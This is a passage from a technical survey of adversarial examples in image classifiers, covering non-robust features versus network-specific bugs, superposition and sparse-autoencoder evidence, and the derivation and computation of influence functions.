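The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$. The second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class $y$, which penalises changes that would push networks in general towards $t$. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ on 98.6% of images and transferred to a freshly trained network on 0.8%. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.6% and transferred on 52.1%.

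He then repeated the next-class experiment. Networks trained on his perturbed images scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. They had learned the visible shapes and nothing useful from the perturbations, so perturbations can fool a network without containing features that help classify new images. Even with ordinary PGD at the same limit, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the new network relied more on the visible shapes than on the perturbations. Ilyas's team had found the opposite with smaller perturbations, scoring 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Non-robust features do seem to exist, but how strongly a network prefers them evidently depends on the set-up.

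Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but lost that robustness by memorising the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image.

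Engstrom and co-authors replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They argued that repairing such faults will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also learn useful but fragile features.

### Measuring the share of bugs

For several years nobody could say how often an ordinary attack exploits features and how often it exploits a fault in one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a measure. They train four more networks exactly like the one under attack, each from different random weights, and average their output probabilities to get $\tilde f$. For an original image $x$ of class $y$ and an adversarial version $x'$ that the attacked network assigns to class $t$, they compute

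$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is its average over pairs of ordinary images from the two classes. A value of 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output as much as replacing a bird with a cat would, while a value near 0 means that their output barely changed. The team calls the cases near 0 adversarial bugs, which are faults specific to one set of weights.

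A separate test supports this reading. The networks were trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, so the features they learned should survive such changes. The team applied the same changes to adversarial images made with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The networks still assigned the target label to 95.1% of the images from ordinary PGD, but to only 3.9% of those from Nakkiran's non-transferring attack. They classified 85.7% of the images from Nakkiran's attack correctly.

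The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column includes only successful attacks, and values of $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10 count as bugs.

| Training | Limit | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
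| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly found bugs, and strong ones almost always altered features. The exact shares depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, bugs make up 23.1% of the successes at 1/255 instead of 64.3%. The 0.2% at 8/255 does not mean that bugs are rare there. An attacker with the larger limit can still make any of the smaller changes, and Nakkiran's method found non-transferring perturbations for nearly every image at 8/255. PGD keeps lowering the loss, and with a larger limit it adds evidence that other networks also respond to.

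Bugs and non-robust features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. For perturbations of size 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy to 79.1%. But the network's features remained as fragile as before. The average $\ell_2$ change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

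### The robustified images under stronger attack

Crawford's team also rebuilt the robustified images. An ordinary network trained on them had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, so the robustness gained from the images falls quickly as the changes get larger. Adversarial training reached 83.2% and 61.6% at the same two sizes. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the largest change in the table from 2019.

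Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, which is evidence against the explanation that the robustified images protect against altered features but not against bugs. Crawford and colleagues then used the newly trained network to generate another set of images by the same procedure. These looked like their starting images, as the control images had. The network had gone back to non-robust features, even though it had trained on images meant to exclude them. The team's explanation is that a robust feature can itself consist of many non-robust ones. For example, a network might detect the outline of a wing from fine patterns along its edge, which an attack can disturb without changing the visible outline. If so, nobody can permanently remove non-robust features from a dataset, because they depend partly on how a network processes the images.

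### Do other training methods find them useful?

All these networks learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings; masked-image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They trained each on robustified images and on images built from an ordinary network's features, like the control set above. They then fitted a linear classifier to the representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images.

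On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, supervised training kept 64.5% of the usual accuracy with the non-robust images, while the diffusion model kept only 14.1%. With robustified images, supervised training kept 88.0% and the diffusion model 86.1%. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning kept 43.3% with non-robust images and 79.1% with robustified ones, and masked-image modelling also did much worse with the non-robust images. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features of the images.

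That conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful". Under the 2019 definition, a feature only has to correlate with the label, and these features do. But the results are evidence against the idea that non-robust features are in the data for any learner to pick up. They also affect how to interpret transfer. Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50. A perturbation that fails on a network trained by another method may still have altered real features of the network it was made for, so a test for bugs should compare networks trained in the same way.

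### Non-robust features on ordinary images

Non-robust features can raise accuracy on images from the same source as the training data and lower it on images from other sources. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). On tissue slides, the network trained on mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. Goh's objection about leakage applies here too, so some of that accuracy may come from robust features.

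The comparison with adversarial training doesn't have this problem. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which analyses how networks pack many features into few units, suggests that adversarial training discourages non-robust features because every feature an attack can flip adds to the loss. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or otherwise degraded them, the adversarially trained network did better, averaging 45.78% against the ordinary network's 24.89%. This reversal occurred on four of the five datasets. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might reasonably prefer the ordinary network, although the team tested only artificial damage, not images from another hospital.

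Fragile features may also mislead a network on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On 10.00% of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.28%, only the adversarially trained one was. When the team removed fine detail from the images in the second group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some improvement was to be expected, because it had misclassified all of them before and any change could only raise its accuracy. When the team transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, it produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. This result is more informative, because it shows that the detail's misleading effect depends on the rest of the picture.

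### What a single adversarial example can show

One adversarial example proves that the network's decision boundary passes within a certain distance of one image. It doesn't establish whether the perturbation altered a feature or hit a bug. To investigate that, a tester can run the perturbed image through a few networks trained in the same way from other random weights. If most of them also switch to the wrong class, the perturbation probably contains something that such networks learn from the data. If they still classify the image correctly, and the attacked network does too after a flip or a small crop, a bug is more likely. Crawford's team expects many cases to lie in between.

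Even a perturbation that transfers doesn't identify the feature, because it still looks like noise. It also doesn't show that the network relied on that feature for its original answer. If adding faint evidence for "cat" to a picture of a bird changes the network's answer, the network responds to such evidence, but its earlier answer may have depended entirely on the beak. To show that networks learn from fragile features, the relabelling experiments had to train a new network on tens of thousands of perturbed images.

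Small perturbations are also a poor way to find many of the cues that developers worry about most. A feature is non-robust if a tiny change can reverse it, whether or not it is a sensible reason for the answer. The water behind a seabird is a bad reason to label the bird a seabird, but it still looks like water after each pixel value changes by 8/255. By the 2019 definition it can be a robustly useful feature, so adversarial training does not train a network to ignore it. Finding that cue takes a larger and more deliberate edit, such as putting the same bird on land.

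## What happens inside the network when an attack succeeds

An adversarial image is almost identical to the original but gets a different class score, so the difference between the two must grow through the layers. Researchers can track this growth by running both images through the network and comparing their activations.

### Units that stop matching their names

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether a unit named after the ordinary images that activate it most still fits that name when the images are adversarial. They attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, making ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, aimed at the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability. For every unit, they collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images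 that activated it most.

One unit near the top of VGG-16 responded to bird heads in real photographs. The adversarial images that activated it most showed many kinds of objects, and the network classified most of them as birds. Adversarial images that showed birds did not activate it. The team found the same pattern across units. The more a unit's top real images were concentrated in a few related classes, the less its top adversarial images resembled them in content and the more closely the adversarial images' target classes matched the real images' classes.

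Dong and colleagues went somewhat beyond their evidence in concluding that units do not truly detect objects or parts. An attack aimed at "bird" has to raise activations that increase the output layer's score for "bird", and the bird-head unit's activation is presumably one of them. The unit may still reliably detect bird heads in ordinary photographs, but its name describes only some of the inputs that activate it, and looking at more real images cannot reveal the others.

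The team also compared whole representations in the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, an adversarial image was on average 1.26 times as far from real images of its original class as those images were from one another. Its distance to real images of the target class was 0.73 times the usual distance between the two classes. So the attack moves the representation towards the target class, but often to a region where real images are rare. A simple detector that flagged unlikely representations could therefore separate real from adversarial images fairly well. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time for AlexNet and 93% for ResNet-18, but the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

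Other researchers have built tools to find the units involved in a particular error. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rank the units of the last convolutional layer by vulnerability and show which image regions excite each one before and after the attack. They chose that layer because its units affect the class scores most directly.

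Dong's team tried to repair the units with adversarial training that also penalized differences between the representations of an image and its adversarial version. Afterwards, the real and adversarial images that activated a unit most strongly usually showed the same things. But the team measured this on the same half-million images, which it had made to fool the original networks. When it attacked the retrained networks with new FGSM images, changing each pixel by at most 5 brightness steps, the networks classified only 3.6% to 10.2% of them correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained networks' bird-head units would still respond mostly to bird heads under a new attack.

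### Embeddings of robust networks

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of one photograph until its embedding nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the changed picture still looked like the original. Two pictures with nothing visible in common can therefore have almost the same embedding, and so almost the same class scores.

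With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the changed picture came to resemble the second photograph. This worked even when the team started from random noise, and for photographs of classes absent from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues used the same operation to build their robustified images.

The effect extends well beyond the small perturbations used in training. When the team limited how far the first picture could move, a small change still brought the ordinary network's embedding close to its target, while the robust network's embedding came close only after a change much larger than any in its training.

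Single numbers in the robust network's embedding were also easier to interpret. The team started from various images and changed the pixels to make one number as large as possible. For the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns such as stripes or red limbs, and the same number gave the same pattern from different starting images. For the ordinary network, the results usually meant nothing to a person. Earlier methods produced better pictures from ordinary networks by adding rules about what natural images look like, but those rules make it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network.

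Most of this evidence consists of sample images that the reader judges by eye. Even a feature that is easy to recognize can be a bad reason for a prediction, as when a network identifies a seabird by the water behind it.

### How a layer can hold more features than it has units

Superposition is one explanation of why ordinary representations are so tangled. It assumes that a layer stores each feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the space of its activations. An image that contains feature $i$ in the amount $a_i$ then produces the activations $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, a later layer multiplies $h$ by $v_j$ and gets

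$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i^\top v_j)$$

The first term is the correct amount. The second is interference from all the other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. Perpendicular directions don't overlap, but a layer of 512 units has room for only 512 of them. If the layer stores more features than that, some must overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the familiar example of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which computes 1,000 class scores from an embedding of 512 numbers.

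The arrangement works on ordinary images because most features are absent from any one image, so most terms of the sum are zero. Adding a small negative constant and then applying ReLU can remove the remaining interference. An attacker, however, can choose a combination of features that ordinary images never contain. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target direction by 0.1, and the attack pushes each of them by 0.05. Each push adds $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ to the target reading, and together they add 0.25. If the pushes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move the reading by about 0.035. A constant of −0.1 would suppress that, but 0.15 of the coordinated push would remain.

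How much the attacker gains depends on the kind of limit. If no single feature may move by more than 0.05, pushing the target feature alone raises its reading by 0.05, while pushing all 51 features raises it by 0.30. If the limit is on the total length of the push, the overlaps add only about 22% to the increase from pushing the target feature alone.

### Toy networks with known features

Testing this explanation requires a network whose features are known, so the first experiments used very small networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated and extended this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

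Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. How often each feature occurs controls the amount of superposition. When every feature is always present, storing extra features would cause too much interference, so the network stores no more features than it has units. When features are rare, it stores more. The features in the experiment ranged from always present to present one time in ten. Gorton and Lewis attacked each network by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input length, then measured the reconstruction error.

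Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack from the 2022 paper. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped clearly once, when networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment and trained the networks adversarially. These networks stored fewer features per unit, and the features overlapped about half as much on average. The networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per unit. Apparently, robustness depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

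### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions $d_i$. It computes a list $z$ of amounts, most of them zero, and training minimises

$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

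The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts. If the layer stores features in superposition, the dictionary should recover their directions.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. One network had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with increasingly large perturbations. At each setting of $k$ (8, 16 or 32), reconstruction error fell as network robustness increased.

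The paper lists the widths of its ResNet-18's four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50. The stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Either the description is wrong or the team analysed a different network. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks still holds if they all had the same design, but calculating features per unit from this paper would require confirming the widths first.

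Reconstruction error is also only indirect evidence of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that more superposition raises the error because there are more features to model, more of them are active at once, and they are more easily confused. They could think of no other reason for robust networks to have a lower error, but adversarial training may also make a layer's units more strongly correlated, and correlated activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis rescaled every unit to the same variance, which doesn't remove these correlations.

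In the same autoencoders, an ordinary image activated 126 dictionary entries on average in the last stage, and a PGD image activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks push many interfering features at once. However, an FGSM image activated only 128. Since FGSM also fools ordinary ImageNet networks on most images, a successful attack probably doesn't need such a large increase.

### Adversarial training can also add features

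If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training ought to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They let $p_i$ be the share of a sparse autoencoder's total activation that falls on entry $i$ and define the number of effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

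$F$ is 100 if 100 entries share the activation equally, and close to 1 if a single entry has nearly all of it. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. In small networks that separated only two classes, the number rose to as much as twice the original. With ten classes it often fell, by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later layers gained many.

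These results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, because some networks became more robust while their measured superposition rose. They may still be compatible with the results of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes. If harder tasks favour fewer features, as Bereska and colleagues found, a reduction would be most likely on ImageNet. $F$ is also an indirect measure, because it depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder and counts features without measuring whether their directions overlap in a way that an attack can use.

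### Predicting the perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues tried to predict the attack itself. They gave a linear network a simple task. Each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and then computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $t$ over class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a fixed length of $\delta$, this change is largest when

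$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the dot product of that class's direction and $w_t - w_s$. For example, if three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from the first class to the second does not change the evidence for the third. If the third direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the attack lowers the third class's evidence by 1.41 times as much as the first's.

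The team used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare these predictions with the perturbations that PGD found. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. On its own, this close match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula follows from linearity and also holds for a network without overlap. The match mostly confirms that PGD finds the steepest direction. Arora (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also warns that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

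In this task the correct class can be recalculated after every perturbation, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer while the correct class stays the same. In the controls, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so the number of classes alone doesn't explain the low accuracy.

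In this setting, the account also explains why some attacks transfer between networks. Networks place features that often occur together in directions that interfere little, so correlations in the data partly determine the arrangement. When all features were independent, networks trained from different random weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were correlated in pairs, 33% did. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement up to rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred.

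The realistic tests mostly used vision transformers rather than convolutional networks, usually with a bottleneck (a narrow layer) added just before the class scores. The team used the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another should affect the scores of all the other classes, then measured how much the actual perturbation changed each score. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions and the attack limit is 2/255.

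| Bottleneck width | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Some of the correlation at width 2 is unavoidable, since there are few ways to move in a plane towards one class and away from another. The pattern also appeared in a convolutional network, a ResNet-50 with the same bottlenecks. Its correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the width grew, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 94%. Transformers without a bottleneck showed the pattern too when strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the representation to a few dimensions.

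Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Goodfellow's linear classifier for 3s and 7s suggests that it isn't necessary. The classifier computes a single score, so it has no competing class directions that could overlap, but FGSM still raised its error to 99%.

### Superposition or non-robust features?

In both the superposition account and that of Ilyas and colleagues, an attack alters evidence that the network uses on ordinary images, and attacks transfer because networks learn similar things from similar data. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiments by proposing that a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features, which another network can then learn. Interference specific to one set of weights could also produce the bugs that Crawford's team measured, but nobody has tested this.

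The two accounts are formally compatible. A reading contaminated by interference is still a quantity computed from the pixels, so if it predicts the label and a tiny change can reverse it, it meets the 2019 definition of a useful non-robust feature. The accounts differ on why the feature is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the images. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one that doesn't.

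An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would keep the training images and the learned features the same and reduce only the overlaps between features. The attacker should then need larger perturbations if the fragility comes from interference, but the network should remain easy to attack if it comes from the images. Gorton and Lewis could not run this experiment because they had no way to control superposition in a real network.

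Widening the bottleneck is the closest to a decisive test so far. As the width increased from 2 to 10, overlap between the class directions fell by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues take this small change in accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. But if interference between class directions were the main cause of the vulnerability, reducing it this much should have raised accuracy under attack far more. The features in the twelve layers before the bottleneck may still have overlapped as much as before, so a decisive test would have to reduce the overlaps there too.

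## How influence functions trace a prediction to training images

An adversarial attack changes the input image and leaves the network's weights alone. Influence functions instead estimate how a prediction would change if the network had been trained without a particular image. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by deleting the image, training again and comparing the outputs, but doing so for every training image in MNIST would take 60,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate all these results from one trained network. The idea comes from statistics, and *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) credits it to Jaeckel, who called it the infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, and to Hampel in 1974. Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

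### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which ordinary training minimises at $\hat\theta$. Koh and Liang add a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of the loss on one example $z$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \big\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original problem. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels $z$'s share of the average, which is the same as deleting $z$. The derivation finds how fast the best weights change with $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, then assumes that they keep changing at that rate until $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

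1. At the new minimum the total slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$.
2. Write $\Delta$ for the shift $\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ and expand both slopes around the old weights:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta \approx 0$$

3. The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, so drop it. This leaves

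$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

4. The loss on a test image changes by its own slope times the shift in the weights (the chain rule). Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on the test image:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Extra weight on $z$ would raise the test loss if its influence is positive, so $z$ harms that prediction, whereas a negative influence means $z$ helps. Deleting $z$ changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

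The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $j$ changes as weight $k$ increases, so the matrix describes how the loss curves around the minimum. Counting $z$ more heavily in the training loss pushes the network's weights against the gradient of the loss on $z$. This push moves the minimum a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely moves it where the loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other training examples would rise quickly. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this by dividing the push by the curvature in each direction.

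The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached its single minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but deep networks generally do not.

### An example with four numbers

For example, suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ estimates a typical value for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$, so the trained weight is the average, $\hat\theta = 4$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta - x$, and the second derivative is always 1, so $H = 1$.

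The slope for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. Deleting 10 means setting $\varepsilon = -1/4$, and the formula predicts that the average will shift by $-(-\frac{1}{4}) \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The actual average of the other three numbers is 2.

A test point at 2 has loss $\frac{1}{2}(2-4)^2 = 2$ and slope $4 - 2 = 2$. The influence of 10 on it is $-(2)(1)(-6) = 12$, so deleting 10 should change the test loss by $-12/4 = -3$. The true change is −2, because the new estimate fits the test point exactly and its loss falls to 0. The table repeats the calculation for all four numbers.

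| Number deleted | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

In every row, the formula gives the correct direction and order but the wrong size. For the number 10, it predicts a test loss of $2 - 3 = -1$, but a squared error cannot be negative.

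The error has two sources. Step 4 treats the test loss as a straight line, although it flattens out as the estimate approaches 2. The predicted shifts are also too small, because step 3 dropped the term that accounts for the curvature lost when an example is deleted. Keeping that term gives $(1 - \frac{1}{4})\Delta = -1.5$, so $\Delta = -2$, which is the exact shift.

In linear and logistic regression, according to *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), the correction amounts to dividing the influence estimate by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when an example's inputs are unlike the others. When a model only estimates the average of $n$ examples, each has a leverage of $1/n$, which is a quarter for four examples and negligible for 55,000. But an unusual example can have high leverage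 even in a large dataset, and omitting the correction can then change how examples rank by influence. In a linear regression from *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), deleting the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction most, but a different point has the highest influence estimate.

### Using the Hessian without building it

A network with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing the matrix at four bytes per entry would take nearly 500 terabytes, and inverting it would take on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid both steps, because the formula only requires the vector

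$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

The vector $s_{\text{test}}$ has one number per weight. The influence of any training image is minus the dot product of $s_{\text{test}}$ with the gradient for that image. Ranking a whole training set for one test image therefore takes one computation of $s_{\text{test}}$ and one pass through the training images.

To find $s_{\text{test}}$, the program has to be able to multiply $H$ by a vector $v$. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

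$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla R(\hat\theta + \delta v) - \nabla R(\hat\theta)}{\delta}$$

Back-propagation can also compute the product exactly, with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. Koh and Liang consider two ways to compute $s_{\text{test}}$ from such products.

The conjugate gradient method avoids inverting the Hessian by minimizing $\frac{1}{2}s^\top H s - s^\top \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ over $s$. The gradient of this expression is $Hs - \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$, which is zero exactly when $s = s_{\text{test}}$. The method chooses the direction of each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. Each step multiplies the full Hessian by a vector, which requires a pass through all the training images. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, note that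 conjugate gradients tend to struggle when these products come from samples of the data instead.

Stochastic estimation, which Koh and Liang took from an algorithm called LiSSA, is designed for samples. It rests on the geometric series $\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which holds for any $a$ between 0 and 2. For $a = 0.5$ the running total is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. Matrices have a matching series, and the following rule adds it up:

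$$s_j = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) + (I - \hat H_j)\, s_{j-1}$$

At each step, the program computes an estimate $\hat H_j$ of the Hessian from one randomly drawn training image or a small batch. Koh and Liang first scale the loss so that its curvature on any single image is at most 1.

The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For a curvature of 0.01, the sum reaches only 63% of its final value after 100 steps and needs 459 steps to reach 99%. Wang and colleagues say the series usually needs thousands of steps. They show that stopping early has roughly the same effect as adding a constant to every curvature, which distorts the flat directions most.

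Small batches can also make the procedure diverge. Suppose that one image in a hundred has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, so that the average is 1, and that the program multiplies each estimate by 0.5. A step on an ordinary image leaves the error in $s_j$ unchanged, while a step on the unusual image multiplies it by $1 - 0.5 \times 100 = -49$. The expected error halves at each step, but the expected squared error grows 25-fold. Koh and Liang's scaling prevents this, but it requires a known upper limit on the curvature, and for a deep network they had to find a workable scale by trial. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) derived a minimum batch size from two properties of the curvature that can be estimated with little computation. For ImageNet networks, they recommend at least 100 images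 per step for ResNet-18 and at least 5 for ResNet-50.

### When the loss does not curve upwards

Training of a deep network usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so the program inverts $H + \lambda I$. A large enough $\lambda$ makes all the curvatures positive.

Later work often replaces the Hessian as well. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) write the Hessian as the sum of two parts in *Better Hessians Matter*. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's scores, and the other from the curvature of the scores as functions of the weights. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, has no negative curvature for the usual losses, so even a little damping makes it invertible. The second part can have positive or negative curvature,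 and most current methods leave it out. It nearly vanishes if the network's scores on every training image are close to ideal.

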